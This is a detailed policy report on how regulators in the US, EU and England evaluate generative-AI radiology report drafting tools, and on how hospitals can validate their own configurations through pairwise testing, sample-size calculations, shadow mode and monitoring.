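The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although both only provide information. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

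FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree, and adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it less directive. The agency may also rank diagnostic tests on samples, measurements and signal processing as more consequential, because users often cannot check the basis for the result. This could affect pathology software and any reporting system that measures a nodule. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also reports that FDA is asking whether functions for generalists should be treated differently from those for specialists. For example, an emergency doctor reading a draft report at night is less able to spot a mistake than the radiologist who signs it in the morning.

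*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, which judges risk by the probability and severity of harm. The comparison works only in part, because the activity axis reflects how likely someone is to catch an error before it causes harm, not how often the software makes one. Two drafting tools could occupy the same place on the grid even if one invents findings ten times as often as the other.

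Covington points out that FDA has not said what evidence it would require for each part of the grid or how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III. A manufacturer can therefore place its product on the grid and still not know how large a study it needs.

### Ten elements to benchmark

The proposed evaluation would start with benchmarking, which means running the device through large sets of standard tests without involving patients. Innolitics describes ten elements, and a manufacturer would choose among them based on the product's purpose and risk. The last column gives examples for the invented chest X-ray tool.

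| Element | What the tests would examine | Example for the chest X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition | Too much or too little urgency | Draft gives prominence to a large pneumothorax |
| Staying within scope | Manipulative prompts, drift beyond the intended purpose, needless refusals | Tool ignores a request for treatment advice typed into the style box |
| Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence | Draft says when the image is unclear |
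| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines and special groups of patients | Draft allows for previous lung surgery |
| Gathering and analysing information | Incomplete reasoning and premature conclusions | Draft considers more than one cause of a shadow |
| Measurement | Calculations, units and implausible values | Tool converts centimetres to millimetres correctly |
| Communication | Clarity and over-reliance by readers | Referring doctor understands the impression |
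| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording and input order | Five drafts of one X-ray contain the same findings |
| Subgroup performance | Differences between groups of people | Accuracy is similar for men and women |
| Agentic conduct | Planning, tool errors and human checkpoints | Tool notices that the archive returned the wrong patient's image |

Reproducibility deserves particular attention in a drafting tool. If a tool mentions a pneumothorax in 95% of its drafts for the same X-ray, and each draft is independent, there is only a 77% chance that five drafts will all mention it. A test that runs the tool once on each X-ray could miss this inconsistency.

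FDA wants manufacturers to set their methods and pass marks in advance. The experts who judge the results should be independent of both the manufacturer and the company that built the foundation model. The same would apply to a language model used as a judge. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA is also considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets or run parts of the assessment.

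The questions in a public test set may already be in a model's training data, which can inflate its score. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) cites an example from computer programming, in which small changes to a well-known benchmark lowered scores by an average of 39.4% across 51 models. A drafting tool trained on public chest X-rays could also get an inflated score on a test that used those X-rays.

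A manufacturer normally derives its pass marks from a specification of what the device should do. Lenz raises the more basic objection that FDA does not explain how to write one for a device whose output varies. An instruction such as "be concise" is hard to test for the same reason.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real clinical use, so FDA would add clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five approaches, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure:

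1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on records from past patients. The chest X-ray tool could draft reports for last year's images.
2. Shadow deployment runs it in shadow mode, as Northwestern did with its pneumothorax alerts.
3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors. This suits a chatbot better than software that reads X-rays.
4. Clinician adjudication asks qualified clinicians to judge the device's output on real cases, with or without knowing its source.
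5. A prospective study follows patients forward while clinicians use the device. It may assign patients or clinicians at random.

The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case. Skipping one is sensible for a tool that only formats a radiologist's text, but the case for one is much stronger when software drafts findings from an image. The earlier steps may not show whether radiologists notice the software's errors, and shadow mode can't show this because radiologists never see the drafts.

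Manufacturers also need something to compare the output with. FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a "median clinician". The two comparisons could lead to different decisions about the same product. A tool that misses 8% of significant findings falls short of a panel that misses almost none, but may equal an ordinary radiologist working alone. FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes but has not proposed any.

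The agency has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has endorsed this trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

Another proposal would help manufacturers that build on other companies' foundation models. The model's developer could voluntarily give FDA a confidential file on its design, training data, known failures in healthcare and plans for announcing updates. The manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own application, but would still have to test its finished product. Innolitics quotes FDA as recognising that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

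### What "as configured" could mean

According to Eglovitch, FDA proposes to evaluate the final device "as configured and intended to be deployed for real-world use", not just the foundation model. A manufacturer could then not rely on a language model's excellent exam results if the manufacturer's own prompts and software made the product less reliable. But the phrase seems to imply that a product has only one configuration.

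On the narrowest reading, the manufacturer would test only the default configuration. That is affordable, but it would provide no direct evidence for any of the three invented hospitals, because each has changed the default. On the broadest reading, the manufacturer would test every configuration a customer could choose. If the chest X-ray tool offers five thresholds, four templates, three writing styles and an optional link to earlier images, there are 120 configurations. Separate switches for 20 findings raise the total to about 126 million.

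A middle course would be to test a sample of configurations in which every pair of settings appears together at least once. Software engineers often use this method, called pairwise testing. For the 120 configurations, 20 well-chosen ones are enough, and adding the 20 switches would barely change that number. The sample would include a configuration with rib fractures switched off and a template that prints "Bones: no abnormality", so the test could expose Hospital B's problem. It could still miss an error that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

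The manufacturer could run the same 500 X-rays through all 20 configurations with modest computer time. Radiologists would then need about 333 hours to review the 10,000 drafts, at two minutes each. The manufacturer could reduce this work by having software compare the drafts and sending only clinically different ones to a radiologist, but it would first have to show that the comparison was reliable.

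FDA could also interpret "as configured" to mean each hospital's actual set-up. This reading would give the most relevant evidence, but the manufacturer cannot know every future customer's choices when it applies. The agency has not said which reading it intends. A manufacturer preparing an application now could reasonably propose the middle course at a meeting with FDA before submitting.

### Clinical evaluation in the European Union

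The Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation for every device. The manufacturer plans it, gathers and assesses clinical data, and decides how much evidence is enough in light of the device's purpose and risk. It has to justify that decision, and the notified body can reject it. The Medical Device Coordination Group's 2020 guidance on software divides the evidence into three parts:

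- Valid clinical association means that the software's output corresponds to a real clinical condition. For pneumothorax this is easy, because doctors already accept that air around the lung on an X-ray indicates the condition. A new score that claimed to predict lung collapse would need evidence of the link.
- Technical performance means that the software reliably produces the intended output from its input. Sensitivity at a stated threshold belongs here, as does the accuracy of a nodule measurement.
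- Clinical performance means that the output is clinically relevant when the intended users apply it to the intended patients. A study of radiologists' signed reports could provide this evidence.

The separate regulation for in vitro diagnostics has a similar structure for pathology software, under the names scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance.

A manufacturer may use data from another company's device if it can show that the two devices are equivalent, including in their software algorithms. This is hard to show for two language models because their makers seldom reveal how they work. The evidence required also depends on the risk class, and Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation. It is uncertain how Rule 11 classifies a drafting tool, so the cost of gathering evidence for one is uncertain too.

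Section 17 of the regulation's Annex I adds requirements for software. The manufacturer must design it for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use, and must limit the risk from a single fault. Development must follow the state of the art in risk management, information security, verification and validation. The manufacturer must also state the software's minimum hardware, network and security requirements.

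Repeatability is a hard requirement to apply to generative AI, which may word a report differently each time. A sensible interpretation would allow the wording to vary as long as the findings, measurements and degree of certainty stay the same. The manufacturer would need to show this by drafting the same report repeatedly, and a template that allows free text would be harder to defend than one with fixed fields.

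The regulation's Annex II requires test results to address all the hardware configurations and operating systems that the manufacturer names in its instructions, but it has no equivalent requirement for templates, thresholds or prompts. A notified body can still ask about these under the general requirements, though different notified bodies may ask for different amounts of testing.

### What the AI Act adds

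An AI system that is a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires a notified body to assess it. This would include image-based drafting tools in class IIa or above. The manufacturer can show compliance with both laws in a single conformity assessment and keep one set of technical documents.

Many of the AI Act's duties, such as those on risk management and documentation, overlap with device law. Its data requirements are more specific. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which the system will operate. A manufacturer selling to outpatient clinics would struggle to meet this requirement with images from emergency departments alone. The Act also requires automatic logs, stated levels of accuracy, and a design that lets people oversee the system and resist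 automation bias.

The EU AI Act calls the data used to tune a model "validation data", while FDA asks manufacturers not to use "validation" for tuning. A company that copies its European file into an FDA submission could therefore appear to have tested its product on the data it used for development.

The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 reportedly moved the date to August 2028. Manufacturers should confirm the date in the Official Journal. The Commission's separate proposal to reform device law would move medical devices to a part of the Act's product list where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. A manufacturer could therefore prepare for duties that never take effect, although good evidence on representative data would still help its clinical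 evaluation.

### Great Britain's older rules and newer work

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require a device to be safe and to perform as its manufacturer intends. The manufacturer must validate software according to the state of the art and carry out a clinical evaluation. The manufacturer judges its own evidence for a class I product, but an approved body reviews the evidence for higher classes.

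MHRA has no detailed equivalent of FDA's draft guidance, but it set out some of its expectations for AI in principles published with FDA and Health Canada in 2021. Under these principles, test data should be independent of the training data, patients should represent the intended population, and testing should take place under clinically relevant conditions. Manufacturers should also examine how the clinician and the software perform together. The principles are not law, but an approved body could reasonably base questions on them.

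MHRA is developing its approach partly through the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators study difficult products together. In the first round, Philips examined software that writes the impression of a radiology report and is similar to the products discussed here. In September 2025, MHRA also set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare, with recommendations planned for 2026. MHRA's July 2026 guidance on AI scribes clarified which products are devices, but it did not set a test for the accuracy of drafted reports.

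### How to score a drafted report

Regulators under all of these regimes expect evidence of performance, but drafted reports have no single performance measure like sensitivity. The most direct method is for radiologists to compare the draft with the image or a reliable reference report and count the errors. A common scheme for chest X-rays sorts errors into six types: an invented finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, an invented comparison with an earlier image, and a missed comparison. The radiologists also mark whether each error is clinically significant. For example, calling a large pneumothorax small would usually count as significant, but misjudging a harmless old scar might not.

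Expert review of reports is expensive, and experts disagree. Reviewers in the Northwestern study all agreed on a report's clinical accuracy in only 61% of cases. A manufacturer should therefore use several reviewers, hide from them which reports came from software, and include reports by radiologists for comparison. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has asked FDA for reference standards validated by experts, rates of invented content in real clinical use, and checks of consistency across similar cases.

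Automated measures take less work. The oldest, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words or phrases that a draft shares with a radiologist's report, so drafts with familiar phrasing score higher. In the following example, each draft's score is the fraction of the reference report's ten words that it contains.

| Report | Text | Shared words | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Small right apical pneumothorax. Heart size normal. No pleural effusion. | | |
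| Draft 1 | Lungs: trace air in the right pleural space at the apex. Heart: not enlarged. Effusion: none. | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Draft 2 | Small left apical pneumothorax. Heart size normal. No pleural effusion. | 9 of 10 | 1 |

Draft 1 is correct but uses another template. Draft 2 puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side, which could lead a doctor to insert a chest drain there. Draft 2 still scores much higher on word overlap. A manufacturer that relied on this measure could raise its tool's score just by testing it at hospitals whose template matches its own.

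Other measures look past the wording. Some extract a list of conditions from each report and compare the lists, but a simple list would score Draft 2 as perfect because both reports mention a pneumothorax. RadGraph F1 compares findings along with details such as their location. GREEN uses a language model to identify matching findings and errors, and calculates:

matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

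Draft 1 has three matches and no errors, so it scores 1. Draft 2 has two matches and one error, so it scores 0.67. These scores rank the drafts correctly, but the formula gives every significant error the same weight. A report with ten correct normal findings and one pneumothorax placed on the wrong side would score 0.91. Regulators should want to see the number of dangerous errors as well as any average score.

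A template can also affect what counts as an error. If Hospital B's short template has no space for rib fractures and the draft omits one, a reviewer might blame the software, the template or the hospital that chose both, but the patient's fracture goes unreported in each case. The manufacturer should therefore score the finished report against the patient's condition, and separately record whether the configuration allowed the software to report the finding. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* favours expert review for this kind of judgement because automated measures handle clinical context poorly.

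### The three hospitals on the grid

FDA's grid has no legal force, least of all for Hospitals B and C, but it is useful for comparing them. A draft that describes findings for a radiologist to check seems to be information that does not direct action. However, Crowell & Moring list assigning a diagnosis among the actions software can take, so an impression of "pneumothorax" might count as action under supervision. Adding "urgent chest drain advised" would make the draft directive under any interpretation.

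An error could have severe consequences at all three hospitals. Pneumothorax is ten times as common at Hospital C as at Hospital B, but the grid is based on the harm a wrong output could cause, not on how often the condition occurs. Three very different configurations therefore fall in almost the same place on it. The table gives inferences about what evidence regulators under each regime would expect for them.

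| | Hospital A, United States | Hospital B, European Union | Hospital C, England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely place on the grid | Information or supervised action; severe consequences | Same | Same |
| General evidence | Tests at independent sites, subgroup results, confidence intervals, user testing | Clinical evaluation in three parts, repeatability, representative data under the AI Act once its duties apply | Clinical evaluation and software validation, or the evidence behind a CE mark |
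| Evidence for its settings | Results at a threshold of 0.30 and a study of how radiologists handle the extra false alarms | Results at 0.70 for outpatients, with eight findings off and the short template on | Results for chest surgery patients without earlier images |

The evidence in the last row would help the hospitals most, but regulators are the least likely to insist on it. FDA's draft comes closest to covering Hospital A's case because it calls for performance at each operating point. For Hospital B, a notified body would have to think of testing the template and the disabled findings together. Hospital C's missing link might never come up if the manufacturer describes earlier images as a normal input.

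### Configurations outside the test set

No regime states when results from tested configurations apply to an untested one. This is easier to work out for thresholds than for other settings. If a manufacturer has tested thresholds of 0.30 and 0.50, the model's sensitivity and specificity at 0.40 must lie between those results for the same images. Testing the ends of a range therefore sets limits on the model's performance within it, and only the radiologists' response to the drafts would need a separate test.

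Prompts and templates have no such order, so testing "be brief" and "use full sentences" does not put bounds on the effect of "be concise". Testing two settings separately also does not show that they are safe together. A regulator could require pairwise tests, restrict customers to tested prompts, or ask the manufacturer to define how similar a new prompt must be to a tested one. FDA, the EU and MHRA have not chosen any of these rules, so a product can reach the market with thorough evidence for its standard prompt and none for the prompts that hospitals write themselves.

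## How can a hospital validate its own configuration?

Local validation tests the exact configuration a hospital will use, with its own patients, scanners, templates and staff. A hospital can do this in stages, beginning with scripted test cases and ending with a supervised launch that it can halt. England comes closest to requiring such a test by law, while hospitals in the United States rely mostly on professional advice. Hospitals and manufacturers disagree about who should do the work and pay for it.

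### What hospitals must do by law

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two clinical safety standards for health software. Developers must assess the risks under DCB0129, and the organisations that adopt their products must do so under DCB0160, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. Under DCB0160, Hospital C needs a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The hospital keeps a hazard log of what could go wrong and, before the software goes live, writes a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

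One hazard at Hospital C is that the software cannot access earlier X-rays. A surgeon might read a draft that doesn't mention any change and conclude that a pneumothorax is stable. The hospital could add a fixed line to the template, "No earlier image available to the software", and record in the log who checked that it prints. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks suppliers for a safety case and hazard log that are good enough for a hospital to base its own assessment on.

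Hospital C must have regard to the current DCB0160, which in practice means it has to consider the standard and needs a good reason to depart from it. This legal duty is weaker than NHS England suggests when it calls the standards mandatory. Since August 2025, health providers have had to comply with any information standard published under an amended section of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and NHS England warns that private providers may face financial penalties if they do not. But the current DCB0160 dates from 2018, and Kemp (2025) explains in *NHS* that older standards keep their former status until the authorities revoke or republish them.

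A new version would carry the stronger duty. NHS England consulted on both standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026. HTN, a health technology news site, reported that NHS England asked whether the standards should apply to medical devices and whether other risk standards should replace them. If NHS England exempted devices without a replacement, Hospital C would lose the main rule requiring it to assess its own installation.

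Article 26 of the EU AI Act places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems. Hospital B would have to follow the instructions for use, monitor the software and assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it. Where the hospital controls the input data, it would have to make sure the data suit the intended purpose. It would also have to keep the software's automatic logs for at least six months. If it had reason to think the software put patients at risk, it would have to suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities.

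Article 26 does not explicitly require a test before use, but a hospital following the manufacturer's instructions must do any local acceptance test they include. The article's duties follow the same delayed timetable as the Act's other high-risk rules for devices.

US device law has no general requirement for a hospital to test a reporting system's settings before using it. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and device-related serious injuries to the manufacturer. Pathology has stricter rules. Before a laboratory reports patients' results from an FDA-cleared test, it must verify that it can match the manufacturer's stated performance. If it modifies the test, it must establish the performance itself. It is less clear whether these rules apply to software that only drafts the text of a pathology report.

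Accreditors and professional bodies fill some of the gap with advice. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on local validation and monitoring with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The American College of Radiology runs a recognition programme, ARCH-AI, for departments that keep an inventory of their algorithms, test them locally and monitor them. Hospitals can lawfully use the software without following the guidance or joining the programme.

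FDA's 2002 guidance for manufacturers, *General Principles of Software Validation*, describes testing at the user's site as an essential part of validation. It recommends a written plan, a record of formal acceptance, and evidence that users understand the software and respond properly to its alarms. The guidance covers the manufacturer's validation, so the hospital's part in it created no separate legal duty. The advice is still sound, but a single test at installation is not enough because an administrator can quickly rewrite a prompt afterwards.

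### Recording the set-up and testing the connections

A test result applies only to the configuration that produced it, so the hospital should record the configuration before testing. The record should include the software and model versions, the full text of every prompt, the template version, the active findings and their thresholds, the terminology mapping, the data links, and the scanners with their software versions. If the product runs on another company's foundation model, the contract should require the manufacturer to disclose which version it uses.

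Hospital IT staff can export the settings to a file and calculate a checksum, a short code that changes when the file changes. Comparing this code each night with the checksum of the approved settings would reveal an edit that an administrator forgot to report, but not a change on the supplier's servers.

The hospital should also set its pass marks before anyone sees a result. It can then test the templates and interfaces with scripted cases, which use invented patients and have known answers. A nodule measured at 9 mm should reach the record system as 9 mm. A case with a missing earlier image should not produce the phrase "no change". Testers should correct a signed report and check that the correction reaches every system that received the original.

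### Twelve tests in place of 49,152

A hospital that has settled on one configuration can limit its testing to that one. But a department may still be choosing, or may want different settings for different specialist teams. Suppose Hospital B's 12 active findings can each be on or off, and its administrators can choose among four templates and three thresholds, giving 2^12 × 4 × 3 = 49,152 configurations. If a radiologist checks 30 scripted cases per configuration at two minutes a draft, each configuration takes an hour, and testing all of them would take one person about 29 working years.

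Pairwise testing covers every pair of settings with 12 configurations, which take 12 hours to test. There are 12 because each template appears once with each threshold. Staff then switch each finding on in six configurations and off in the other six, choosing them so that every template and every threshold appears with that finding both on and off. No two findings can have identical or exactly opposite on-off patterns, because some pairs of settings would then never occur. Free software can produce a suitable list of configurations.

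Like any pairwise set, these 12 tests can miss a fault that depends on a combination of three settings. The tests combine each template with each threshold only once, with any given finding either on or off, so they skip half of the 288 combinations of a template, a threshold and the state of one finding. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 24 configurations.

Pairwise testing also needs a fixed list of options, so it cannot cover a text box where administrators write their own prompts. It finds only settings that conflict with each other, so Hospital B must still test its chosen configuration for clinical accuracy on real cases.

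### How many past cases are enough?

The hospital next runs the chosen configuration on its own past examinations. It should take consecutive cases, including blurred and incomplete images, and leave out any that it used to choose the settings. Reviewers need a definition of a serious error before they start. One workable definition is any error that could change a patient's treatment, such as reporting a pneumothorax on the wrong side.

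If reviewers find no serious error in 300 reports, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 1%. This is because the chance of finding no errors at a true rate of p is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A department that produces 50,000 reports a year could still have up to about 500 drafts with a serious error.

The same reasoning gives the chance of seeing a particular fault. If a fault affects 1 report in 200, the chance that it appears at least once in 300 reports is 1 − (199/200)^300, or 78%.

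| Reports reviewed | Highest likely error rate if reviewers find none | Chance of meeting a 1-in-200 fault | Chance of meeting a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 26% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 39% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 78% | 26% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 95% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The College of American Pathologists recommends that laboratories use at least 60 cases to validate a system for diagnosing from digital slides. Sixty cases may be enough to compare diagnoses made on a screen with those made through a microscope, but they are too few to find rare drafting errors.

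The table assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the chance of detecting the 1-in-200 fault in 300 reports falls from 78% to 70%. It also assumes that errors occur at random. If a fault affects only one portable scanner that takes 5% of the X-rays, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of its images, so the hospital should add more from that scanner.

Testing for rare diseases also requires extra cases. At Hospital B, 300 consecutive X-rays would include about three with a pneumothorax, far too few to measure sensitivity. The hospital could assemble a set of known cases, but it should report those results separately, because a set with an unusually high share of disease cannot show what proportion of flags will be right in everyday use.

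### Running in shadow mode

Archived cases are usually complete, but live images and patient details can arrive late or not at all. Shadow mode exposes these gaps, so the first check is to compare the number of drafts with the number of eligible examinations. This comparison would reveal a fault like the computer timeout in Aberdeen.

The hospital can also count how often the software flags each finding. At Hospital A's threshold, the manufacturer's figures imply 143 pneumothorax flags per 1,000 X-rays, including both correct and false flags. The count will vary by chance, but if those figures hold at the hospital, it should almost always fall between 110 and 176. If the software raised 250 flags, the hospital would need to find out what was different about its patients, images or installation.

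Shadow mode raises an ethical problem when the hidden software flags something urgent before the clinical team knows about it, as happened at Northwestern. A hospital could let a radiologist outside the clinical team see urgent alerts and intervene. The test would then measure less exactly what happens without the software, but preventing serious harm matters much more.

### A supervised start and rules for stopping

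Only live use can show whether radiologists catch the errors in drafts. The hospital can start with a few trained radiologists and one type of examination, during daytime hours only. A second radiologist then rereads a sample of cases without seeing the draft. The hospital should count errors in drafts separately from those that remain in signed reports, because a tool that makes fewer errors may still be more dangerous if radiologists overlook them.

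Some errors, such as a draft that describes another patient's image, should stop the software immediately. For other serious errors, the hospital can set a limit in advance. Suppose it will tolerate these errors in 1% of drafts and decides to pause the software if three or more of the first 100 drafts contain one. Software with a true error rate of 1% would trigger the pause about 8% of the time, and software with a rate of 5% would trigger it 88% of the time.

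One named person should have the authority to switch the software off without waiting for a committee. The department also needs a way to keep reporting afterwards, which is harder if it has already cut staff because it expected faster work.

### When to test again

England's safety standards provide for repeat assessments. Gillian Merron, the minister for patient safety, wrote in a 2024 letter about electronic patient records that the standards cover the technology's whole life cycle, including version upgrades (Digital Health News, *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*). A hospital can scale each repeat test to the size of the change.

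| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or edited template | Default sentences contradict the active findings, or fields lose detail | Scripted cases, data export and a sample of drafts |
| New scanner or scanner software | Scores rise or fall | Known cases from that scanner and a count of flags in shadow mode |
| New threshold | More missed disease or more false alarms | Known cases at the new threshold, then a supervised start |
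| New software version | Any function may behave differently | Scripted cases, past cases and a short shadow run |
| Change by the foundation model's supplier | Findings or expressions of doubt change without notice | The same tests as for a new software version |
| New patient group | The software may perform worse, or the use may fall outside its intended purpose | Legal check, then past cases from that group |

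A supplier's update to the foundation model is the hardest change to notice, because every setting at the hospital stays the same. According to Covington, FDA is asking how manufacturers could detect such updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. A hospital can also run the same 50 past cases through the software each week and compare the clinical content of the drafts. If an update altered 5% of drafts, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 would change. Some drafts differ between runs even without an update, so the hospital needs to measure that variation first.

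### Monitoring and the FDA's two consultations

Performance can also decline without any single event that would prompt a new test. A hospital could review 25 randomly chosen reports each month and track the number of flags, missing drafts and edits. A fall in edits is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the drafts have improved or that radiologists have stopped reading them carefully.

FDA first asked about this kind of monitoring in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which proposed no new rules. The agency observed that manufacturers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as clinical conditions change. It asked how people measure performance in real use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they balance automated checks with expert review. It also asked about obstacles and patient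 privacy.

According to Arnold & Porter, FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests that closer monitoring might justify less certainty before sale. The monitoring it describes includes repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of output and watching for a decline in performance. Lenz thinks FDA may need new legal powers for some of this. She points out that current quality rules require new verification when a manufacturer changes the design, but generative AI's performance may drift without a distinct change.

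Using monitoring to replace some of the manufacturer's evidence would move part of the testing to hospitals that are already treating patients with the device. This is easier to defend for software that rearranges a radiologist's text than for software that reads the X-ray, because the radiologist can check the text against what they wrote. In both cases, monitoring can replace the missing evidence only if someone has a duty to monitor the software and the power to stop it.

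### Who should do the work and pay for it?

FDA's discussion paper would make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and payers, according to MedTech Dive. The agency received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Healthcare providers largely want responsibility for generative AI medical devices to stay with the companies that make them. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups consider these companies best equipped to evaluate the tools. The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations to the FDA on 19 October, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA* (2026).

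The American Hospital Association had replied to FDA's first consultation a year earlier. In *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), it argued that hospitals struggle to find flaws in models whose workings they cannot see. It wanted FDA to set monitoring standards for vendors, including performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, not clinicians, to do the monitoring, according to MedTech Dive.

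Manufacturers oppose new duties after sale, though they do not deny that they already have some. In comments on the 2025 request, the trade association AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules already provide for monitoring (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. The Aberdeen study is strong evidence against that view, because a scanner update sharply raised the recall rate of a model that had not changed.

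The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. Manufacturers and the American Hospital Association also favour a risk-based approach, but this agreement does little to settle who should test a local template. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include manufacturers, foundation model companies and health systems, wants the FDA to assess specific tasks instead of general competence, and to give examples of when a shadow-mode test provides enough reliable evidence to support a review.

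Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient rights group, told the FDA that a faulty AI device can lead to extra visits, extra tests and confusion about a changed care plan. Neither side usually measures these effects, and a hospital that counts only errors in reports would miss many of them.

The hospitals' argument is strongest for the model itself, because the manufacturer can inspect the model, compare its results across many customers and correct it. But the manufacturer may never see a template that Hospital B wrote last week, and it cannot observe how Hospital B's radiologists respond to drafts. RAPS reported that Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo told an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI that local governance is "probably the most important thing" because values are often local.

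A fairer division of validation work would make each party responsible for what it controls. The manufacturer would supply a safe test mode, a way to export the configuration, advance notice of model changes, and evidence for every setting it offers. The hospital would test its own data links, the templates and prompts it writes, and how its staff use the drafts. The manufacturer should pay for repeat tests required by its updates, and the hospital should pay for testing any unusual templates it requests.

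Hospitals would still pay for testing indirectly if manufacturers were responsible for it. The American Hospital Association complains in its letter that vendors often pass FDA application fees on to customers through higher prices, and they could do the same with monitoring costs. Even so, spreading the cost of testing the model across all customers is cheaper than having each hospital repeat the work.

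The association also wants FDA to exempt decision-support software from any monitoring standards if it falls outside device law. A tool that summarises a radiologist's findings could then leave out expressions of doubt, and no one outside the hospital would have a duty to check for such omissions.

### What a small hospital can manage

Small hospitals have the least capacity for this work. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that some rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff for governance and ongoing measurement, and that many of them have therefore not adopted AI tools. It asked federal agencies to work together on training, technical help and possible grants.

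Offering fewer choices reduces validation work the most. A small hospital can keep the manufacturer's tested thresholds and prompts, use one template and prevent staff from changing the settings. It could test 30 scripted cases in an hour and review 100 past reports in about three hours. Even if the hospital found no serious errors in those 100 reports, the true rate could still be 3%, so it should limit early use to examinations that a radiologist will read promptly and in full. A hospital with 5,000 chest X-rays a year would need about three weeks in shadow mode to collect another 300 reports.

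Hospitals can also pool their results. If three hospitals use the same configuration and each reviews 100 reports without finding a serious error, they have 300 reports between them. But the pooled limit of 1% applies to their average error rate, and one hospital's rate could be higher. Pooling works well for finding faults in a shared prompt or template, but each hospital still needs to check its own scanners and data links.

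A shared testing service could maintain a private set of difficult cases, employ expert reviewers and rerun its tests whenever a foundation model changed. Hospitals would no longer have to repeat those tests separately, and the results would be more credible than a manufacturer's own, provided that the manufacturer did not choose the cases or control publication. AdvaMed has made "AI assurance labs" one of five areas in its AI policy roadmap, according to Arnett, and FDA is considering independent organisations for some premarket testing.

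The service could also test a copy of a small hospital's templates and prompts before the hospital installed them. But it could not check remotely whether an X-ray taken overnight reached the software, or whether the only radiologist on duty read the draft before signing it.
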